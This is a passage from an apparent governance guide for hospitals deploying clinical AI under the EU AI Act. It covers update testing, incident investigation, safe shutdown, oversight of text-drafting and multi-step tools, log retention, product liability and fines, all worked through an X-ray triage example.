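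Suppose the new version misses 30 of the 680 known urgent images that the old one caught, but catches 10 that the old one missed. The share of urgent images caught falls by about three percentage points. That fall could be due to chance if the hospital had tested each version on different patients. On the same images, a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand tests. The hospital should refuse the update or ask for an explanation.

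The contract should let the hospital keep the old version during this test. An urgent security repair is a sensible exception, and IT staff can install it at once if the provider states that the model and threshold have not changed. A quick run on a few hundred stored images would confirm that the scores are the same.

Hospitals should be careful about changing an AI system themselves. Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, warns that an organisation that significantly changes a system, or departs from its instructions, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. Retraining the X-ray model on local images could have this effect, but choosing another threshold within the range the instructions allow should not.

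### Incidents

Suppose a patient with a collapsed lung waits five hours because the tool did not flag the X-ray, and then needs intensive care. The patient safety lead should secure the image, its score, the software version and the times when staff took, opened and reported the image. The lead overseer can then look for similar images.

Investigators also need to ask what would have happened without the tool. During those five hours, about three flagged images would have arrived and moved ahead of this one, adding about nine minutes to the wait at three minutes each. The rest of the delay would have occurred anyway, unless staff had taken the missing flag as reassurance. A ward doctor who would otherwise have phoned the radiologist may have decided there was no hurry, which investigators could learn only by interviewing the doctor.

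The hospital may still have to report the case even though the direct delay was small, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to health that an AI system causes indirectly. According to the radiology commentary *The AI Act*, the hospital may need to notify the existing medical device regulator of a safety incident and a different authority of a breach of fundamental rights. The lawyer should have contact details for both before launch.

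The hospital also needs the vendor to explain what caused an incident. The guide's example contract gives the vendor 48 hours to do this for any high-priority incident. The vendor may not find the cause that quickly, so the contract should at least require, by then, a first assessment and advice on whether to keep using the tool.

### Stopping the tool safely

Some faults, such as results attached to the wrong patient or flags that disappear, call for stopping the tool immediately. A moderate fall in sensitivity does not, because at 85% the ranking still moves 170 of 200 urgent images forward in the queue.

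The committee could therefore use two limits. At 23 unflagged urgent images in a quarter, the data scientist would investigate. At 28, the hospital would return to the last version that passed its tests or, if that is impossible, switch the ranking off until someone has explained why the tool missed so many. Chance alone would produce 28 or more in about 0.3% of quarters. The duty to suspend use under Article 26(5), once it applies, takes precedence over both limits.

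For a full stop, staff would follow this procedure:

1. The overseer on duty switches off the ranking and tells IT staff, the radiologists and the committee's chair.
2. IT staff return the queue to order of arrival and remove all flags from the screen, so that nobody mistakes an unflagged image for a safe one.
3. A radiologist looks briefly at every image already waiting, starting with those from intensive care and the emergency department.
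4. Until the tool returns, radiographers phone a radiologist when an image looks urgent, and ward doctors do the same when they are worried about a patient.
5. The overseer notes the time, the reason and the software version.

Checking 30 waiting images for 20 seconds each takes ten minutes. Without this check, an urgent image that had been near the front of the queue could fall behind hours of routine work.

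The right fallback depends on the tool. In the guide's example, a named clinician disables the treatment suggestions but leaves the patient's data on the screen, because the specialists still need the data for their discussion. AESIA likewise combines immediate deactivation with a continuity plan for restoring the work the system supported.

Before the hospital restarts the tool, the data scientist should run the repaired version on the images that revealed the fault and on a wider sample, in case the repair has caused a new problem. Radiologists also need to know what changed, or some will distrust the tool for months and others will assume it can no longer fail.

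### Withdrawal

A hospital may withdraw a tool because it performs badly, the provider stops supporting it, or the hospital no longer needs it. Withdrawing it suddenly is risky if the department has come to depend on the ranking. The hospital could switch the tool off for one weekday a month during its last three months, measure how long urgent images wait, and change the staffing if necessary.

IT staff must then remove every connection to the tool and every copy of its scores in other systems. An old score left in a patient's record could mislead a doctor years later. The lawyer checks that the provider has returned or deleted patient data as the contract requires, and the clinical engineer closes the tool's entry in the register.

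If the hospital withdraws the tool because of a fault, it also has to decide whether to review old images. One quarter's X-rays include more than 8,800 that the tool did not flag, and re-reading them all at three minutes each would take about 440 hours. A corrected version or another product could score these images first, and radiologists would then re-read only the ones it flags. If the review reveals findings that still need treatment, the hospital should contact the patients.

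### Tools that draft text

The X-ray tool gives one simple answer that the hospital can later compare with a radiologist's report. A note-drafting tool produces a page of text that may be mostly right but contain one false sentence or omit an allergy. If the example hospital's doctors use it for 100,000 notes a year, comparing every draft with its recording would take more than 8,000 hours at five minutes each.

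Most note-drafting tools are not high-risk under the Act, but hospitals still have good reason to supervise them. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) calls for human review, fact-checking, privacy safeguards and clear accountability when software drafts clinical documents.

The doctor remains responsible for reading the draft, but the hospital can direct the doctor's attention to the details that matter most. The screen could ask the doctor to confirm medicines, doses, allergies and the side of the body separately from the rest of the text. Ordinary software could compare the first three with the patient's record and mark any difference. It would miss an allergy that the patient mentioned for the first time and the draft left out, so someone must also check a sample of drafts against the recordings.

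If reviewers find no serious error in 300 randomly chosen notes, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 1,000 notes a year. A larger sample would narrow the range. It is also worth reviewing extra notes from consultations where errors seem more likely, such as those with an interpreter or several people talking.

The share of drafts that doctors sign unchanged has the same weakness as an override rate, because it rises both when drafts improve and when doctors stop reading them. If the hospital keeps both the draft and the signed version, it can check whether doctors corrected the errors that reviewers later found in the sample.

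Updates are harder to notice than with the X-ray tool. Many drafting products depend on a language model from another company, and Khan and Saeed point out that this company may change the model without any action by the hospital. To detect such changes, the hospital can keep a fixed set of perhaps 50 consultations recorded by actors. Each week the tool drafts notes from these recordings, and staff check them against a list of facts that each note must contain. A sudden change in the results would reveal an unannounced update.

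### Tools that act in several steps

Some AI tools carry out a series of actions. One might read a referral letter, search the patient's record, choose a clinic, book an appointment and write to the patient. If each of these five steps is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the whole series is right about 90% of the time. In a hospital with 20,000 referrals a year, the tool would make at least one error on around 1,900 of them.

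If the tool misreads the referral at the start, every later step can be consistent with that mistake, and a member of staff who checks only the final letter may not notice that it invites the patient to the wrong clinic. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may not be feasible where several AI systems interact.

Asking for approval at every step would create 100,000 requests a year, and staff would soon approve them without reading them. The hospital should decide in advance what the tool may do alone, based on how much harm an action could cause and how easily someone could undo it.

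| Action | Control |
|---|---|
| Read a record or prepare a draft | The tool acts alone, and staff check a sample of complete cases |
| Book a routine appointment | The tool acts alone up to a daily limit, and staff can reverse the booking |
| Cancel an appointment, order a scan or send a test result | A named person approves the action first |

IT staff should enforce these limits through the tool's access rights, because blocking its account from ordering scans is a stronger safeguard than instructing the model not to order them. Reviewers should follow sampled cases from the referral letter to the final action, because checking steps separately would miss a mistake that passes from one to the next.

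Stopping such a tool also takes more preparation. If someone switches it off after it has cancelled a patient's old appointment but before it has booked the new one, the patient has no appointment. The tool should therefore book the new appointment before cancelling the old one, and keep a list of unfinished tasks that staff can read when it is off. During a drill, the overseer could stop the tool halfway through ten test referrals and check whether staff can complete all ten by hand.

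## Keeping proof of oversight and knowing who is liable

If an AI tool contributes to a patient's injury, the hospital may have to prove years later that its oversight was working when the injury happened. The AI Act lets authorities fine the hospital but has no rule on compensating the patient, as Shaverdov, Volkwein and Grau (2026) point out in *AI based medical devices*. Compensation depends on national negligence law and on a new EU product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026.

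### Records that show oversight worked

A hospital can easily document that it appointed and trained an overseer, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) calls this kind of procedure a poor proxy for a real ability to override a system. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. The hospital therefore also needs to record whether the overseer had the information, time and power to change what happened.

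| Record | What to keep | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment and training | Names on the rota, their powers, their scores on test images | A competent person was on duty |
| What the clinician saw | Score, flag, place in the queue, times of opening and reporting | Whether the tool could have influenced the report, and how long the reading took |
| Software version | Version, threshold, date of each change | The hospital had tested the software that produced the result |
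| Overrides | The clinician's decision and a short reason | The clinician used independent judgement |
| Committee decisions | The evidence, the decision, the person responsible, the deadline | The hospital acted reasonably on what it knew |
| Stop tests | Date, who gave the order, minutes until the ranking stopped | Someone could really stop the tool |

The score alone does not establish what the radiologist saw. If the hospital hides flags until she has recorded a first opinion, the log needs to include both the time the software produced the flag and the time it appeared to her.

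Recording a reason for every override can become a burden, because radiologists at the example hospital will probably reject about 3,900 flags a year. Choosing a reason from a short menu takes perhaps five seconds, which adds up to between five and six hours a year for the whole department. The hospital could reserve written explanations for rarer decisions, such as moving an unflagged image to the front of the queue or switching the tool off. Staff should record each decision when they make it and put a date on anything they add later, because a court will give less weight to an account written after the patient complained.

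### How long to keep logs

Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, as far as they control those logs. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. According to the radiology commentary *The AI Act*, the provider has to build the logging function, and the hospital stores the logs once the tool is in use. If the logs are stored on the provider's servers, the hospital may not control them, so the contract should entitle it to a copy.

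Six months is far too short a time to keep records that may be needed in a liability claim. A patient generally has three years to bring a product liability claim after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. For injuries that take a long time to appear, claims can be brought up to 25 years after the product went on the market, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), a law firm's survey of national rules.

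Medical record rules also require longer storage. German doctors must keep treatment records for ten years after treatment ends, and French hospitals usually keep them for 20 years after the patient's last visit. National law determines whether an AI score belongs in the medical record. The case for including the score is strong if the radiologist saw the flag before writing the report.

The GDPR forbids hospitals to keep personal data for longer than they need it. This applies to logs linked to patients, which contain health data, and to reading times, which are personal data about staff. The right to erasure has an exception for data needed for legal claims, but this does not justify keeping everything indefinitely.

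The example hospital could store one short entry per image (score, flag, threshold, version and times) for as long as it keeps the medical record. It could delete routine technical logs, such as network errors, after a year and keep monthly totals without names for longer. After a serious incident, IT staff should pause the deletion of anything connected with it. Patients can generally request a copy of their own data, so the hospital should expect some to see the image entries.

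### Who may have to compensate the patient

A clinician can be liable for negligence, although in many public systems the patient claims against the hospital or its insurer rather than the doctor. The hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own mistakes, such as an unsafe rota. The provider can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), still allows claims under national law based on contract or fault, so a patient may be able to pursue both the hospital and the provider.

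The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in February 2025, and Bauer notes that nothing has replaced it.

### Software as a product

The product liability directive of 1985 left it unclear whether software counted as a product in its own right. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so the old rules continue to cover tools sold before then.

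A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but Wolf Theiss describes several rules that help:

- If the patient presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes a defect.
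- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.
- Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

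The company can rebut all these presumptions. Under Article 13 of the directive, however, it cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the radiologist also missed the finding. It may still be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

A hospital that only uses a tool is not its manufacturer. But if it retrained the X-ray model on its own images, it might count as having substantially modified the product. It could then be liable as a manufacturer, and the disclosure rules would apply to it directly. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), another law firm's guide, warns that courts may require a party to organise its evidence in an understandable form, and that communications with in-house lawyers are not confidential in many member states.

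Not every country has finished reforming its product liability law. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Slovakia has since finished too. The German parliament passed its reform in October (coalition press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the new rules apply there from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). In late November, Wolf Theiss listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as unfinished. In the summer, Reed Smith had found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

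A country that passes its national law late can leave a gap, because a directive normally cannot impose duties on a private company until national law does. Bulgaria's draft would close the gap by applying retroactively to products marketed after 8 December. Poland's draft would keep the old rules for products sold before its new act takes effect, so a patient's rights could depend on whether the hospital bought its tool a few weeks before or after the act took effect.

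### Following or rejecting AI advice

The test for negligence is whether a professional acted as a competent colleague would have in the same situation. Courts usually rely on medical experts to judge this, as Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) explain in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*. There is little case law on doctors who follow or reject AI advice, so this ordinary test is the best available guide.

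A radiologist who barely looks at an image because the X-ray tool did not flag it would probably be negligent if she missed an obvious collapsed lung. Liability is less clear when the software finds patterns that no clinician can see. Giorgetti and colleagues argue that such a system is closer to a joint decision-maker than to an X-ray machine, because it processes information into a recommendation instead of only recording the patient's condition. They think it would be unreasonable to place the whole burden on the doctor.

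Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* that a clinician also fails in a professional duty by refusing, without justification, to use a tool proven to reduce errors. Their argument is ethical, but courts may come to agree once a tool becomes part of normal practice. It does not require doctors to accept every result. Rejecting a single flag from the X-ray tool, for example, is easy to defend because about five in six flags are false alarms.

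Doctors can also err when the software agrees with them. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate that clinicians wrongly accept the AI's confirmation of their first impression in 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI are. A radiologist may take it as the same kind of confirmation when the software flags nothing.

### One missed finding under three sets of facts

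In October 2030, a ward patient at the example hospital has a portable X-ray that shows a collapsed lung. The tool does not flag it, the radiologist reports the X-ray as normal, and the patient needs intensive care the next morning. A second radiologist then finds the collapsed lung on the original image. The provider first sold the tool in 2027, and the hospital's country has implemented the new directive. By October 2030 the AI Act's duties clearly apply to the hospital too.

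Suppose first that oversight was sound. The hospital had tested this version, its results were within the committee's limits, and the radiologist had her usual three minutes for the image. She had caught 18 of 20 urgent findings in her last test.

Suppose instead that managers had cut the reading time for unflagged images to one minute after buying the tool, and that two radiologists had complained in writing but nobody had replied.

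In the last version, the reading time was normal, but the hospital had installed the faulty update described earlier. The data scientist had warned the committee in the spring that the tool was failing to flag far more of the urgent portable images. The committee postponed the item twice and did not tell the radiologists.

| | Sound oversight | No time to check | Ignored warning |
|---|---|---|---|
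| Radiologist | Liable only if a competent colleague would have seen the finding | May share liability, but has a strong defence | Unlikely to be liable unless the finding was obvious |
| Hospital | Pays if the radiologist was negligent | Probably liable for how it organised the work | Probably liable for leaving a known fault in place |
| Provider | Probably not liable, because one miss is consistent with the stated sensitivity | Liable only if the tool or its instructions were defective | Probably liable for the faulty update |

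If oversight was sound and the collapsed lung was hard to see, the patient may receive nothing. Good records would then protect the hospital but do little for the patient. Sweden and Denmark reduce this problem by compensating many avoidable injuries without proof of fault.

Even if the radiologist had no time to check, the patient must still show that more time would probably have made a difference. With the catch rates assumed earlier, a rushed radiologist misses 50 of 100 unflagged urgent images and an alert one misses 15. Lack of time would account for up to 35 of the 50 misses, or 70%. That could persuade an Irish court, which decides on what was more likely than not. German courts usually require near certainty, though they reverse the burden of proof after a gross error. French courts can award part of the damages for a lost chance of a better outcome.

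The ignored warning raises a similar question, which is whether the old version of the software would have flagged this patient's X-ray. The old version would have left 16 urgent portable images unflagged a year and the new one leaves 52, so the update accounts for about 36 of the 52 (69%). The provider could settle the question by running the old version on the same X-ray, which is a good reason to record the software version and require the provider to keep earlier versions available.

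### Fines under the AI Act

A deployer that breaches its duties under Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or, if it is a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The percentage sets the maximum only when turnover is above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a small private clinic with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000. These fines are not paid to the patient.

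If the hospital's oversight was sound, the missed X-ray would probably not justify a fine, because Article 26 does not require a hospital to prevent every error. The one-minute reading time may breach the duty to support overseers. Ignoring the warning is more serious because it probably breaches the duty to suspend a tool that may present a risk.

When authorities set a fine, they consider the harm, whether the hospital was negligent, what safeguards it had, and whether it reported the breach itself. Giving them incorrect or misleading information can bring a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A hospital that rewrote its minutes after an incident could therefore commit a second offence.

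The €15 million fine does not apply to breaches of Article 27 on impact assessments or Article 4 on AI literacy. Member states can still penalise these breaches, because the Act requires them to set penalty rules for any infringement. The 2026 amendment expressly allows national penalties to include fines as well as warnings and non-monetary measures.

Authorities cannot fine a hospital for breaching Article 26 until that article applies to the tool. The earliest date is December 2027, for emergency triage software. For most AI devices the date is August 2028, but for older systems meant for public authorities it can be as late as August 2030.

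Each member state decides how far authorities may fine public bodies, so a public hospital could face the full amount in one country and only a warning in another. Data protection law gives states the same choice, and their rules differ widely. Germany exempts most public bodies from fines, while Sweden caps their fines at 10 million kronor. Portugal's data protection authority fined the public hospital Barreiro Montijo €400,000 in 2018 after finding that too many staff could open patients' records.

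In Germany, managers may also face personal fines. Shaverdov and colleagues explain that the draft law implementing the AI Act relies on the country's general law on administrative offences, which allows fines on individuals who neglect their supervisory duties. They expected the draft to stall, but parliament scheduled a vote on the government's bill for 11 June 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*).

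### Whether naming an overseer puts the blame on the wrong person

Giorgetti and colleagues fear that doctors will become a "liability sponge", a phrase they take from Elish and Hwang for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's mistakes. They imagine a clinic that buys an accurate sepsis or cancer tool, asks doctors only to approve its output, and gives them more patients because approval is quick. The doctors soon approve almost all of it. When an error harms someone, the doctor's signature draws attention away from the clinic that designed the work and the company that designed the tool.

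Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that the clinician should remain accountable. They say software cannot be a moral agent, because it cannot understand moral norms or take responsibility for a choice. They believe a vulnerable patient needs someone who can, and that only the clinician can fit a statistical prediction to that patient's life and wishes. Brazil's medical rules also leave final responsibility with the treating doctor.

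Their argument shows that the software cannot be responsible, but it does not follow that the clinician must answer for everything the software does. The managers who set the reading time and the engineers who released the update are moral agents too. Omeljančiuk and colleagues also want to prohibit forced automation and let clinicians keep real authority, so they should agree that a radiologist with one minute per image does not deserve most of the blame.

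The AI Act's fines apply to "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers and others in the supply chain, but not a hospital's employees, so they are not aimed at the overseer. A civil court could still treat the appointment as evidence of what the overseer was supposed to do. The risk that Giorgetti and colleagues describe is therefore real, but it comes mainly from vague appointments and poor working conditions.

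The hospital can reduce it by writing down what the overseer cannot control as well as what she can. For the X-ray tool, the appointment letter could state that she may switch off the ranking but does not set the threshold, test updates or decide how many images each radiologist reads. The letter should also confirm that the hospital's insurance covers her. Insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so the lawyer needs to check whether the policy covers every tool.

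Some personal responsibility is still reasonable. If the overseer on duty sees flags attached to the wrong patients, has the power to switch the tool off and does nothing, it would be unfair to blame only the organisation.

### Whether committee minutes protect or expose the hospital

Minutes can show that the committee looked at the right evidence and made a defensible decision, even if a patient later came to harm. They can also prove that the hospital knew about a danger, and in the case of the ignored warning they would probably be the patient's best evidence.

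The committee would be unwise to write down as little as possible, because the data scientist's emails and the tool's logs would still exist, and without minutes nobody could show that the committee had a good reason to wait. Authorities could also take the lack of records as a sign of poor safeguards.

The AI Act does not make committee minutes confidential. Since the 2026 amendment, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which may request them from the hospital (European Parliament and Council). If a tool worked badly for one ethnic group, the committee's discussion of those results could reach an equality authority even if no patient sued.

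Some national laws protect records of safety work. Italy's 2017 law on medical liability prevents courts from obtaining or using minutes and documents from clinical risk management. German law restricts the use of internal error reports against the person who filed them. American federal law protects some material that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations. An oversight committee's records might not qualify, because the committee also approves purchases and manages ordinary operations.

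The example hospital could keep its incident analyses separate from the committee's minutes. The patient safety team would analyse incidents under whatever protection national law offers, while the committee would record facts, decisions and deadlines in its minutes, assuming that a judge may read them. Legal advice should go in another document, though the lawyer should not promise that it will stay confidential.

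Suppose the committee learns that the tool left 13 of 50 urgent portable images unflagged, above the limit of eight. If the minutes read only "performance data noted", they prove that the members knew about the problem but not that they acted on it. A better entry would give the figures, record that the committee decided to restore the old version, and name the engineer who must do it by the next day. If the committee had good reason to keep the new version for another week, the minutes should give that reason and describe how radiologists would check portable images in the meantime.
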